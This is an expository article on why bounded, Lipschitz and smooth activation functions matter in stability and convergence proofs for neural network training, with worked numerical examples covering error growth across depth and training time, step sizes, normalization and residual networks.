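# Why Lipschitz and bounded activation functions matter in stability proofs for neural network training

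## The conditions on an activation function and how errors grow

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed scalar function σ, the activation function, to the result. Sigmoid and tanh are two S-shaped choices of σ; ReLU, one of the most popular, replaces every negative number with zero. If σ were linear, the whole network would be linear no matter how many layers it had, so a deep network needs a nonlinear σ to represent nonlinear functions.

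Gradient descent and its variants train a network by repeatedly calculating how the error on the examples changes with each weight, then moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A small disturbance can spread in two ways. A change in an early layer passes through every later layer, and a change at an early training step alters the starting point of every later step. Stability proofs bound the resulting difference, and they usually begin by assuming a limit on σ's output, its slope, or how fast its slope changes. School calculus and one lemma about accumulating errors are enough to see why these conditions help and why the bound is often so large.

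### The network and its gradient

Let L be the depth, meaning the number of weight matrices, and m the width, the number of units per layer. An input x passes through the network by the rule

h₀ = x, zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁, hᵢ = σ(zᵢ) for i = 1, …, L,

where Wᵢ is the matrix of weights in layer i and σ acts on each entry of the vector zᵢ separately. The output is f(x) = h_L, a single number. Computing these values from the first layer to the last is the forward pass. Many networks leave σ out of the last layer, and most add a constant, the bias, to each weighted sum; neither habit alters the arguments in an important way.

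With one unit per layer and L = 2 the network is f = σ(w₂σ(w₁x)), and the chain rule gives

∂f/∂w₂ = σ′(z₂)·h₁ and ∂f/∂w₁ = σ′(z₂)·w₂·σ′(z₁)·x.

Take tanh for σ, with x = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The forward pass gives h₁ ≈ 0.76 and f ≈ 0.91, and the derivatives with respect to w₂ and w₁ come to about 0.13 and 0.15. Both contain the factor σ′(z₂), so it saves work to start at the output, move backwards and reuse each factor. This is the backward pass, or backpropagation. In the notation of Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, the general rule is

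δ_L = σ′(z_L), δᵢ = σ′(zᵢ) ⊙ (Wᵢ₊₁ᵀδᵢ₊₁),

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry and δᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to zᵢ. The gradient of f with respect to Wᵢ is then δᵢhᵢ₋₁ᵀ, a factor from the backward pass times a factor from the forward pass.

The loss ℒ(W) is the average error over the examples, for instance the average of (f(x) − y)² over pairs of an input x and its correct answer y. Gradient descent changes the weights by

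W(k+1) = W(k) − η∇ℒ(W(k)),

where η is the step size. K steps of size η amount to a training time T = ηK, so 100 steps of size 0.01 make one unit of training time. If η shrinks to zero while T stays fixed, the jumps merge into a continuous curve, the gradient flow, which solves the differential equation dW/dt = −∇ℒ(W). As Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, point out, gradient descent is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme, applied to that equation. The trajectory is the sequence (or curve) of weights that training passes through.

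### Four conditions on σ

An activation is bounded if |σ(z)| ≤ B for every z and some fixed B. It is Lipschitz if

|σ(u) − σ(v)| ≤ C|u − v| for all u and v.

An activation function σ is Lipschitz if there is a constant C such that |σ(x) − σ(y)| ≤ C|x − y| for all x and y. The smallest such C is its Lipschitz constant, which for a differentiable σ is the least upper bound of |σ′|. An activation is smooth if σ′ is itself Lipschitz, which for a twice differentiable σ means that |σ″| is bounded. (Elsewhere in mathematics, "smooth" often means infinitely differentiable.) An activation has linear growth if |σ(z)| ≤ a + b|z| for all z and some constants a and b.

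A Lipschitz activation always has linear growth, with a = |σ(0)| and b = C. Few other implications hold among these conditions. The function sin(z²) is bounded, since it stays between −1 and 1, but it is not Lipschitz, since its slope grows without limit. The function z² is smooth, since its derivative 2z has Lipschitz constant 2, but it is neither bounded nor Lipschitz, and it grows faster than any linear function. ReLU is Lipschitz but not smooth, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, zero.

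| Activation | Formula | Bound on output | Lipschitz constant | Lipschitz constant of the derivative | Linear growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| tanh | (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)) | 1 | 1 | 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77 | a = 1, b = 0 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^z) | none | 1 | 1/4 | a = ln 2, b = 1 |
| GELU | zΦ(z), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution | none | about 1.13 | √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 | a = 0, b = 1 |
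| SiLU | z/(1 + e^(−z)) | none | about 1.10 | 1/2 | a = 0, b = 1 |
| ReLU | max(z, 0) | none | 1 | none | a = 0, b = 1 |
| Square | z² | none | none | 2 | none |

Several of these entries follow from the derivative of the sigmoid s, which is s(1 − s). *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) rewrites this as 1/4 − (1/2 − s)², which cannot exceed 1/4. The derivative of softplus is the sigmoid, so 1/4 also bounds the second derivative of softplus. The second derivative of the sigmoid is s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), which is largest in absolute value at s = (3 ± √3)/6, where it reaches 1/(6√3). Because tanh(z) = 2s(2z) − 1, the bounds on the first and second derivatives of tanh are 4 and 8 times those of the sigmoid. A separate calculation in *Aggregation Buffer* (2025) shows that the slope of GELU peaks at about 1.129, at z = √2.

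Published values do not always agree. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), notes that earlier work sometimes gives the sigmoid a Lipschitz constant of 1, where the exact value is 1/4. A constant of 1 is still a valid upper bound, but over ten layers it inflates an estimate by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) harmlessly rounds 0.096 up to 1/10. Mu and Klabjan bound the second derivative of SiLU by 1/4, which is too small because the second derivative equals 1/2 at z = 0. Their theorem still holds because they use the largest of all the constants, or 1 if that is larger, in every estimate.

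### Where each condition enters

Start with the forward pass, where the question is how large the vectors hᵢ can become. If σ is bounded, every entry of hᵢ has size at most B, so the length ‖hᵢ‖ is at most B√m whatever the weights are. Linear growth gives something weaker,

‖hᵢ‖ ≤ a√m + b‖Wᵢ‖·‖hᵢ₋₁‖,

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix Wᵢ can stretch a vector. Large weights now produce large outputs, and the factors multiply from one layer to the next.

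Now change the weights from W to V, and let g stand for the layer outputs under V, as h does under W. The weighted sums in layer i differ by

Vᵢgᵢ₋₁ − Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ = Vᵢ(gᵢ₋₁ − hᵢ₋₁) + (Vᵢ − Wᵢ)hᵢ₋₁.

The term with gᵢ₋₁ − hᵢ₋₁ carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the term with Vᵢ − Wᵢ adds a new one. Because σ is Lipschitz, applying it enlarges the total by a factor of at most C. The new difference is proportional to ‖hᵢ₋₁‖, so bounding it also requires the size estimate from the forward pass. If σ is bounded, the new difference is at most B√m‖Vᵢ − Wᵢ‖, which does not depend on the weights in earlier layers. This is the main reason proofs for tanh or sigmoid are shorter than proofs for softplus.

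The backward pass multiplies by σ′ once per layer, so if σ has Lipschitz constant C, ‖δᵢ‖ is at most C^(L−i+1) times the product of the norms ‖Wⱼ‖ over the layers after i. Bounding σ does not help here, because a bounded function can have an arbitrarily steep slope.

The second derivative enters when one asks how much the gradient changes as the weights change. In the two-weight network the answer takes one more differentiation:

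∂²f/∂w₁² = σ″(z₂)·(w₂σ′(z₁)x)² + σ′(z₂)·w₂·σ″(z₁)·x².

Each term contains σ″ exactly once. Both ReLU and z² make stability proofs difficult, because with ReLU the gradient can jump as z₁ crosses zero, and with z² the factors σ′ are unbounded.

One term of the same formula contains w₂², and taking w₂ large and w₁ small makes that term arbitrarily large, even for tanh. So the loss need not be smooth when the activation is, where a smooth loss is one whose gradient has a single Lipschitz constant valid for all weights. Mu and Klabjan prove that for L layers the change in the gradient of f is at most the change in the weights times a polynomial of degree 2L − 2 in the size of the weights. For L = 2 the degree is 2, which matches the w₂² term. A Lipschitz constant for the gradient, called β from here on, exists only on a region where the weights stay bounded, so a proof has to show either that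 training stays in such a region or that the weights leave it slowly.

### How errors accumulate over training

Training is stable when a small change to its setup changes the trajectory by a bounded amount. The change can be to the starting weights, the data (one example replaced by another) or the width (m units instead of infinitely many). In each case, we compare two trajectories, W(k) and V(k), and bound the gap E(k) = ‖W(k) − V(k)‖. Networks of different widths have different numbers of weights, so in that case we compare matched units or averages over units.

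Suppose that W(k) follows a gradient G and V(k) follows a slightly different gradient H. Suppose further that G has Lipschitz constant β, and that G and H never differ by more than ε at the same point. Subtract the update rule for V from the one for W. The old gap E(k) carries over. Because the trajectories sit at different points, the gradients pull them apart by at most ηβE(k), and because the gradients themselves differ, by at most a further ηε. Hence

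E(k+1) ≤ (1 + ηβ)E(k) + ηε.

If both trajectories start at the same point, then E(0) = 0, E(1) ≤ ηε and E(2) ≤ ηε(1 + (1 + ηβ)). Continuing in this way produces a geometric series:

E(K) ≤ ηε[1 + (1 + ηβ) + … + (1 + ηβ)^(K−1)] = (ε/β)[(1 + ηβ)^K − 1].

Since 1 + x ≤ e^x for every x, it follows that

E(K) ≤ (ε/β)(e^(βηK) − 1) = (ε/β)(e^(βT) − 1).

This is the discrete form of Grönwall's inequality; Thomas Hakon Grönwall published a version for differential equations in 1919. If the starting points differ, the initial gap adds a term e^(βT)E(0). The rate β and the error ε may also vary from step to step. *Discrete Grönwall inequality*, in the Lean library of computer-checked mathematics, covers that case, and the exponent becomes η times the sum of the rates β(k). A sharply curved region therefore increases the exponent only through the steps the trajectory spends there.

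The bound fails abruptly. Suppose η = 0.01, β = 2 and the gradients differ by ε = 10⁻⁶. After 500 steps, βηK = 10 and the bound is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × (e¹⁰ − 1), or about 0.011. It passes 1 at about step 725, and after 1,000 steps, when βηK = 20, it is about 240. If the weights are of size 1 or 10, no gap could be that large, so the bound is useless. Making ε ten thousand times smaller postpones the failure by only about 460 steps, because the bound grows linearly with ε but exponentially with training time. Without the feedback term, 1,000 steps would add up to a gap of only 10⁻⁵.

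Replacing (1 + ηβ)^K with an exponential explains little of the large value in this example, since the exact product gives about 199 instead of 240.

Errors can actually grow this much. Suppose the loss of a single weight w is −(β/2)w², which is shaped like a hilltop. Its gradient is −βw, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two runs by exactly 1 + ηβ. If the runs start at the same point and the gradient of one carries an additional constant ε, the gap after K steps is exactly (ε/β)[(1 + ηβ)^K − 1], which in the example is the 199 just mentioned. If the loss is instead (β/2)w², the gradient has the same Lipschitz constant, but each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηβ. The gap then never exceeds ε/β, which is 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the example, however long training lasts. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the gradient changes but does not determine whether nearby trajectories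 spread or converge, so a proof that uses only this constant has to allow for the hilltop at every step. Petersen and Zech prove convergence for losses that curve upwards everywhere, but note that the loss of a neural network typically does not have this shape.

For gradient flow the recurrence becomes dE/dt ≤ βE + ε, and the bound has the same form. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to compare a network of width m with its infinite-width limit. It follows a small set of averages over the units and bounds the gap between the two networks' averages by e^(βT)(E(0) + Tε). The test used a ReLU network with one hidden layer, over a stretch of training in which no unit crosses the kink at zero. With widths from 60 to 1,920 and 36 random starts per width, the gap in the outputs fell roughly as m^(−1/2), the same rate at which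 the random gap at the start shrinks. The training time was only 0.17, so e^(βT) stays close to 1 unless β is large, and the experiment is much stronger evidence for the dependence on width than for the exponential factor.

### Exponential in depth, exponential in training time

Proofs about deep networks contain two products that are easy to confuse, since both end up as exponentials.

A disturbance that enters at the first layer is multiplied by at most C‖Wᵢ‖ at each layer it crosses, so its total growth is bounded by a product of about L such factors. Over twenty layers, factors of 2 multiply to about a million, and factors of 1/2 to about a millionth. Petersen and Zech illustrate the shrinking case with a chain of n activations that has a single bias at the start. When the slope of σ never exceeds 1 − δ, the derivative of the output with respect to that bias is at most (1 − δ)^n. For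 the sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4, ten activations push the derivative below one millionth. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and it means that a small Lipschitz constant helps stability but can hinder learning.

The other product runs over training steps, with factors 1 + ηβ. Each factor is close to 1, but there are many of them, and their product is at most e^(βT), where the training time T is the step size η times the number of steps. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves T and this bound unchanged, so the growth is exponential in training time, not in the number of steps.

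Keeping every C‖Wᵢ‖ at or below 1 stops the layer product from growing with depth, but gradients may vanish. The product over training steps can't be controlled this way, because 1 + ηβ exceeds 1 for every positive η. A proof must instead keep the training time short, make β small, or show for some other reason that trajectories do not spread apart. Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, are an intermediate case. If each correction has size proportional to 1/L, the layer product is (1 + c/L)^L, which stays below e^c however deep the network is.

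The constant β also contains the product over layers, because it describes the gradient of the whole network. This puts an exponential in depth inside the exponent of e^(βT). For example, if β = 2^L and T = 1, three layers give e⁸, about 3,000, and six layers give e⁶⁴, about 6 × 10²⁷. A constant that a theorem describes only as "depending on depth" may be this large.

### Stationary points and global minima

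A bound on the gap between two trajectories does not determine where either one ends up. A stationary point is where the gradient is zero, and a global minimum is where the loss is as low as it can be. Every global minimum of a differentiable loss is stationary, but many stationary points are not even local minima.

If the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant β and the step size satisfies η ≤ 1/β, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇ℒ‖². A nonnegative loss can fall by at most its starting value ℒ(W(0)), so after K steps the smallest squared gradient norm along the way is at most 2ℒ(W(0))/(ηK). Smoothness therefore guarantees that gradient descent, run for long enough, reaches a nearly stationary point, but not that the loss is small there.

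Two examples show that a stationary point can be a poor solution. Petersen and Zech consider the function σ(b − σ(x)), where σ is the ReLU and b is a trainable bias. If b is negative, the output and its derivative with respect to b are zero for every x, so gradient descent can never change b. A smooth activation doesn't remove the problem. Take σ(z) = z and two weights a and w, with output aw, target 2 and loss (aw − 2)²/2. At a = w = 0 the gradient is zero and the loss is 2, although a = 1, w = 2 gives a loss of 0. Gradient descent with a small step size, started at a = 1 and w = −1, keeps a = −w at every step and converges to a = w = 0. This point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, so almost any small change that moves the weights off the line a = −w lets gradient descent escape.

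Reaching a global minimum takes an additional inequality, such as

‖∇ℒ(W)‖² ≥ 2μ(ℒ(W) − ℒ*),

where ℒ* is the lowest possible loss and μ is positive. Under this condition, which bears the names of Polyak and Łojasiewicz, the gradient can vanish only at the minimum, and each step of gradient descent multiplies the excess loss ℒ(W) − ℒ* by at most 1 − ημ. A bounded, Lipschitz or smooth activation does not supply the inequality. Proofs that do reach a global minimum typically establish some version of it along the trajectory, and Mu and Klabjan list what such proofs usually require in exchange: very wide layers, particular random starting weights, or restrictions on the data.

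## How strongly a deep network reacts to a change in its weights

The constant β, which limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, contains a product over the layers. Herrera, Krach and Teichmann (2020), in *Local Lipschitz Bounds of Deep Neural Networks*, work out how large that product can get. They bound the Lipschitz constants of a network and of its gradient with respect to the weights, whereas earlier work mostly bounded the reaction to a change in the input. They also prove lower bounds, which imply that no single constant holds for all weights.

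The upper bounds assume that the activation satisfies |σ| ≤ B, |σ′| ≤ C and |σ″| ≤ D, as sigmoid and tanh do. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the same three limits as a standard assumption. The weights must also lie in a bounded set, which here means ‖Wᵢ‖ ≤ R for every layer.

Some training methods keep the weights in such a set by themselves. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1, 1 − ηλ, at each step. If the rest of the step has length at most η, weights that start within length 1/λ stay within it. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) justifies the assumption this way. Plain gradient descent has no such guarantee, because its step length grows with the gradient.

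### From one layer to the next

The network has L layers with an activation, followed by a linear output f = z_{L+1} = W_{L+1}h_L, so it has L + 1 weight matrices. Let W and V be two settings of the weights in the bounded set, and let ρ be the length of V − W, with all the weights treated as one vector. For each layer i, we want a number sᵢ such that the weighted sums zᵢ under W and V differ by at most sᵢρ.

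In the first layer z₁ = W₁x, so s₁ = ‖x‖. In a later layer the inherited difference grows by a factor of at most CR, and the change in Wᵢ adds at most B√m·ρ. Hence

sᵢ = q·sᵢ₋₁ + B√m, with q = CR,

and after L layers and the linear output

s_{L+1} = q^L‖x‖ + B√m·(1 + q + … + q^(L−1)).

The bound B limits the disturbance that a weight change introduces, while C affects how that disturbance grows through later layers. However large the weights in layer 3 are, a change to W₄ disturbs z₄ by at most B√m per unit change in W₄, because B limits the size of h₃. C, the bound on σ′, enters through q, which multiplies the accumulated disturbance at each layer. If q < 1, earlier disturbances fade and s_{L+1} stays bounded at any depth. If q = 1, s_{L+1} grows linearly with depth, and if q > 1, it grows exponentially.

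The recursion gives a slightly loose bound because it allows every layer to change by the full ρ, although ρ limits the change across all layers together. Accounting for this improves the bound by a factor of at most √(L+1).

Suppose a network has ten layers of two units, a single input x = 1 and weights between −1.5 and 1.5. A 2 × 2 matrix of such weights can stretch a vector by a factor of 3, and the output row can stretch it by a factor of about 2.1. With tanh, where B and C are both 1, the recursion bounds the change in the output per unit change in the weights at about 71,000. With the sigmoid, the bound is about 4. Both functions have B = 1, but the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, which reduces q from 3 to 0.75.

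### A network that attains the growth

A large upper bound may reflect nothing but a crude proof, so it matters whether some network really reacts this strongly. For weights of size γ, Herrera, Krach and Teichmann have a lower bound of

(Cγ)^L · m^(L−1/2),

and the tanh network above attains it. Set W₁ to zero and every other weight to γ. All the weighted sums are then zero, which is where tanh is steepest, so each activation passes a small disturbance on at full strength. Now change W₁ a little, by the same amount for every unit. Each matrix between layers adds up m equal contributions and multiplies the disturbance by mγ, and the output row multiplies it by γ√m. With L layers there are L − 1 matrices between them, and the factors multiply to the expression above.

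For C = 1, γ = 1.5, m = 2 and L = 10, the result is 1.5¹⁰ × 2^9.5, or about 42,000, so the upper bound of 71,000 is too large by at most a factor of 1.7.

A change of 0.0001 in the length of W₁ moves the output of this network from 0 to about 2.6. At a constant rate of 42,000 it would have reached 4.2, but the output must stay between −3 and 3 because tanh stays between −1 and 1 and the output weights sum to 3. Boundedness limits how far the output can move, but not the gradient, which is the rate at which the output starts to move.

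The lower bound grows without limit as γ increases, even with tanh and a single hidden layer. So no single Lipschitz constant holds for all weights, and a theorem that assumes one for an ordinary deep network needs a bounded weight set or some substitute. The bound grows exponentially with depth whenever Cγm exceeds 1.

The tightness of the upper bound depends on how the weights are limited. With a limit on each weight, as here, the ratio of the upper to the lower bound approaches 1 + B√m/((q − 1)‖x‖) as depth increases, so it does not keep growing. If the only limit is instead that the vector of all the weights has length at most Γ, any one matrix could have norm Γ, and a layer-by-layer bound allows the norms of the L matrices after the first to have a product of Γ^L. But the matrices cannot all be that large at once, and the product of their norms is at most (Γ/√L)^L. The layer-by-layer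 bound is therefore too large by a factor of L^(L/2), which is 100,000 for L = 10.

### Outputs without a bound

Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, has no bound on its output. Its linear growth gives

‖hᵢ‖ ≤ √m·ln 2 + R‖hᵢ₋₁‖.

The output bound therefore compounds too, and the fixed term B√m in the recursion for sᵢ becomes a term that grows like Rⁱ. Each layer's weight change is now multiplied by roughly R^L at the output, and the L + 1 resulting terms are added together. For R above 1, the bound on the change in output was already exponential in depth, and losing the bound on σ adds a further factor proportional to depth.

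The table applies the recursions to the network with ten layers of two units.

| Activation | Bound on the length of h₁₀ | Bound on the change in output per unit change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| tanh | 1.4 | 71,300 |
| Softplus | 70,700 | 552,000 |

The growth is again real, since with every weight at 1.5 the softplus network has an output of about 100,600 and a gradient of length about 116,000. The tanh network's output never exceeds 3, and its gradient can come close to that length only near special points such as W₁ = 0.

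*Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for ReLU networks. When all weights and shifts lie between −1 and 1 and the inputs between 0 and 1, the entries of a layer's output are at most the product of (width + 1) over the layers before it. The network's output then changes by at most L + 1 times the full product, multiplied by the largest change in any single parameter. The product appears because outputs can grow from layer to layer, and the factor L + 1 comes from summing the effects of the changes in each layer. The only property of ReLU that the proof uses is its Lipschitz constant of 1. ReLU's jump in slope becomes an obstacle only when the gradient must be stable too.

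### How σ″ enters

The gradient with respect to Wᵢ is δᵢhᵢ₋₁ᵀ, and the output recursion already controls the change in hᵢ₋₁. What remains is the change in δᵢ. Three things in the backward rule for δᵢ move when the weights move: the slope σ′(zᵢ), the matrix Wᵢ₊₁, and the sensitivity δᵢ₊₁ from the layer above. Let eᵢρ bound the change in δᵢ. Then

eᵢ = D·sᵢ·R·‖δᵢ₊₁‖ + C·‖δᵢ₊₁‖ + C·R·eᵢ₊₁,

where ‖δᵢ₊₁‖ stands for its largest possible value, and e_{L+1} = 0 because the output is linear. The slope σ′(zᵢ) can change by at most D times the change in zᵢ, which is where σ″ and the number sᵢ come in. Every other term in the formula would be there for a linear activation too.

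The term with D is also what makes the gradient bound so much worse than the output bound. In the forward pass sᵢ grows like q^(i−1), and in the backward pass δᵢ₊₁ grows like q^(L−i), so their product is of order q^(L−1) at every layer. Backpropagating the resulting change in δᵢ to the first layer adds another factor of q^(i−1), which brings the total to about q^(2L−2) for the top layers. The Lipschitz constant of the gradient is therefore roughly the square of the network's.

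In the tanh example, with D ≈ 0.77, the recursion bounds the change in the gradient with respect to W₁ by about 1.6 × 10⁹ per unit change in the weights, of which the terms without σ″ contribute only about 145,000. The true value is not far below the bound. At W₁ = 0 the output has a slope of about 42,000 in the direction that changes both units equally. After a move of length 0.0001 in that direction, the last layers have begun to saturate and the slope has fallen to about 8,700. The gradient has therefore changed at an average rate of 3.3 × 10⁸, about a fifth of the bound.

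### From the constant to a step size

Herrera, Krach and Teichmann use their constants to set the step size of AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent that shortens its steps as gradients accumulate. When all weights share one step size, it can take the form

η_k = α/√((αβ)² + G_k),

where G_k is the sum of the squared gradient lengths over the steps before step k, and α > 0 is free to choose. The first step size is 1/β and later ones are smaller, so every step lowers the loss by at least (η_k/2)‖∇ℒ‖².

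From here the argument for plain gradient descent needs only small changes. Write ℒ₀ for the starting loss and G for the sum of squared gradient lengths over all K steps. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the sum of η_k‖∇ℒ(W(k))‖² is at most 2ℒ₀. No step size is smaller than α/√((αβ)² + G), which gives

αG ≤ 2ℒ₀·√((αβ)² + G).

Solving for G yields G ≤ 2βℒ₀ + 4ℒ₀²/α². At least one of the K gradients must have a squared length no larger than the average, so

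smallest ‖∇ℒ‖² ≤ (2βℒ₀ + 4ℒ₀²/α²)/K.

Plain gradient descent with step size 1/β has the same bound without the second term. When each gradient is computed from a random sample of the examples, sampling noise slows the guaranteed rate from 1/K to about 1/√K.

The guaranteed rate can be too slow to be useful because β can be very large. Suppose the tanh network is trained on a single example with input 1 and correct answer 0, with squared error as the loss. At W₁ = 0 the second derivative of the loss is 2 × 42,000², or about 3.5 × 10⁹, so β is at least that large and the safe step size is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Starting from a loss of 1, training would then need about 7 × 10¹¹ steps to guarantee a gradient shorter than 0.1. Practitioners use step sizes many orders of magnitude larger, and training usually works because the weights rarely pass near the points that determine β.

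The argument also assumes that training never leaves the bounded set on which β holds, an assumption that Mu and Klabjan do without.

### Ways to keep the product small

The lower bound grows with both width and depth. The factor m^(L−1/2) arises because m units of the same sign add up at every layer. If each weight is at most c/m instead of a fixed γ, the expression becomes (Cc)^L/√m, which no longer grows with width. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* generalises this by measuring a layer's output with an average over its units instead of a sum. On a bounded weight set, the loss then has a Lipschitz constant that depends on the depth but not on any of the widths.

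Batch normalization, a routine part of many networks, rescales each unit's values across a group of examples. It can make a deep network much more sensitive to changes in its weights, even though it keeps every layer's output the same size. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove this by constructing networks with linear activations and weight matrices of norm at most 1 whose sensitivity to the weights grows exponentially with depth.

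The cause is the slope of the rescaling. Dividing a vector of length 0.01 by its length multiplies any sideways change by 100, and the factor grows as the vector shrinks, so no fixed C holds for the operation. In the construction, two settings of the first layer's weights are exponentially close, but one gives an output matrix with linearly dependent columns and the other gives one with barely independent columns. The later layers amplify the second matrix until its columns are well separated, but they can never make the first matrix's columns independent, so the two outputs end up a constant distance apart.

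Soleymani and colleagues tested the version of the theorem that concerns changes in the input, on networks of width two. The amplification grew exponentially with depth for pairs of inputs built according to the proof, but hardly grew for random pairs of nearby inputs, even at the 95th percentile. This suggests that random disturbances seldom trigger the instability. It still matters for theory because the loss inherits the exponential constant, and for losses that are not smooth, the known guarantees have step counts that grow polynomially with that constant. A guarantee can therefore depend exponentially on the number of weights even when it seems not to depend on that number.

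Residual networks are a more reliable solution. With the rule hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + (c/L)·Fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁), the layer product stays bounded at any depth. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (Wong, Xu et al., 2026) shows that the same scaling controls the gradient. Changing the weights of one layer moves the output by O(1/L), so the total over L layers is O(1). For the second derivative, the proof counts pairs of layers. Each of the L pairs that repeat the same layer contributes O(1/L). Each of the roughly L² pairs of different layers contributes O(1/L²), because each layer has its own factor of c/L. Both sums stay bounded as L increases.

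The result assumes that every correction Fᵢ has Lipschitz constants that do not depend on depth. For standard layers, this again requires bounded weights and conditions on the activation. The result measures a change in the weights by the largest change in any one layer, which suits methods that update all layers by similar amounts. Its constant does not depend on depth but can still be large, because it contains e raised to c times the Lipschitz constant of Fᵢ.

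Wong and colleagues tested whether the best step size stays the same as depth changes, as the theory suggests. They trained GPT-2 language models of width 256 with 2 to 128 layers. With the optimizers Muon and MOGA, the step sizes that gave a low training loss were similar at all depths. With AdamW, the best step size decreased in the deepest models. These results fit the theory but do not isolate its effect, because the best step size also depends on the length of the gradients, which the smoothness constant does not determine.

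### Random weights instead of the worst ones

Training starts from random weights, which typically stretch vectors far less than the worst case. A large m × m matrix of independent entries with variance 1/m can stretch some vector to about twice its length, but on average it leaves the squared length of any given vector unchanged. Small random deviations accumulate instead. Because each layer has finitely many units, its average output differs a little from that of an infinitely wide layer, and this difference carries over to the next layer.

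Celli (2026) measures the total effect in *Wide neural networks with general weights*. The weights are independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by √(C_W/m), and the biases are normally distributed with variance C_b. For a single input, the output of an infinitely wide network is normally distributed over the random draws. Celli bounds the distance between that distribution and the actual one at width m, and the bound depends heavily on whether the activation function σ is bounded.

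For a Lipschitz activation with no bound on its output, the error is at most of order

√(L/m) · 2^(R′L²·log₂(5·2^(L+1)/log₂(5·2^(L+1)))),

where R′ is a constant that does not depend on L or m. The logarithm itself grows in proportion to L, so the exponent grows like L³. Celli's result lets the depth increase with the width only up to the cube root of about half of log₂ m. At a million units per layer, that is a depth of two.

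For an activation that is both bounded and Lipschitz, the error is at most of order

√((1/m)·(1 + r + r² + … + r^(L−1))), with r = 6C_W/(πC_b).

If r ≤ 1, the error is at most of order √(L/m). If r > 1, it grows exponentially with depth, like r^(L/2). For example, when C_W = C_b = 1, r is about 1.9, so ten layers contribute a factor of about 25.

The proof for bounded activations follows the same pattern as the recursion for sᵢ. It controls the average of σ² over the units of a layer, which sets the variance of the next layer's inputs. Because σ is bounded, each layer adds a chance deviation of at most a constant divided by m, regardless of the layers below. Because σ is also Lipschitz, so is σ², and the deviation inherited from the layer below is multiplied by at most a fixed factor r. Without the bound, σ² can grow like the square of its input, so the proof has to control high moments of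 every layer's outputs. This requires the weights to have finite moments up to order 5·2^(L+1), which is 10,240 for ten layers. With bounded σ, a finite sixth moment is enough.

The condition r ≤ 1 looks safe only when C_W is at most 1, because Celli's inequality for a single layer multiplies the inherited error by 6C_W²/(πC_b), but the next line has C_W instead of C_W².

The exponent of order L³ reflects the method of proof more than the unboundedness of the activations. Celli also treats ReLU and the identity function with normally distributed weights, choosing the variances so that signals neither grow nor shrink with depth (C_b = 0, with C_W = 2 for ReLU and C_W = 1 for the identity). Both functions are unbounded, yet the error is of order √(L/m) in each case. Celli attributes the looser bound in the general theorem mainly to a moment inequality that covers many weight distributions and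 is far from sharp for normal ones.

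## Gradient descent when the weights may grow without limit

Textbook convergence theorems for gradient descent need a Lipschitz constant β for the gradient that holds for all weights, and the loss of a deep network has no such constant. Sun (2019) sees no simple way to close this gap rigorously in *Optimization for deep learning*. The theorems still apply if the weights stay in a bounded region, but they do not show in advance whether a training run will stay there.

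### What goes wrong without a single constant

Gradient descent can diverge even with two weights and a linear activation. Suppose the output is w₁w₂, the target is 0 and the loss is (w₁w₂)²/2. If both weights start at the same value w, they stay equal, and each step replaces w with w(1 − ηw²). With η = 0.1 and a start at 4, the weights go to −2.4, then −1.02, and shrink towards zero. With a start at 5, they go to −7.5, 34.7 and −4,139. Training diverges when the starting value satisfies ηw² > 2, so every fixed step size has starting points from which it diverges.

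A bounded output function and a penalty on large weights do not guarantee that the gradient is Lipschitz. *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) contains an example with both: a chain of four weights, a sigmoid at the end, and a loss that includes half the sum of the squared weights. To see why the gradient has no Lipschitz constant, set w₁ to 0 and the other three weights to w. The sigmoid's input is then 0 and its output is 1/2, however large w is. The derivative of the loss with respect to w₁ is −w³/2, while at the origin it is 0. The gradient thus changes by at least w³/2 over a distance of √3·w, and the ratio of change to distance grows like w².

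Shrinking the steps on a fixed schedule does not rule out divergence. Patel and Berahas (2022), in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, studied schedules whose step sizes tend to zero while their sum grows without limit. Assuming only that the gradient has a Lipschitz constant on each bounded region, they constructed examples in which the loss diverges and the gradient stays away from zero. They also proved that the gradient tends to zero when the weights stay bounded.

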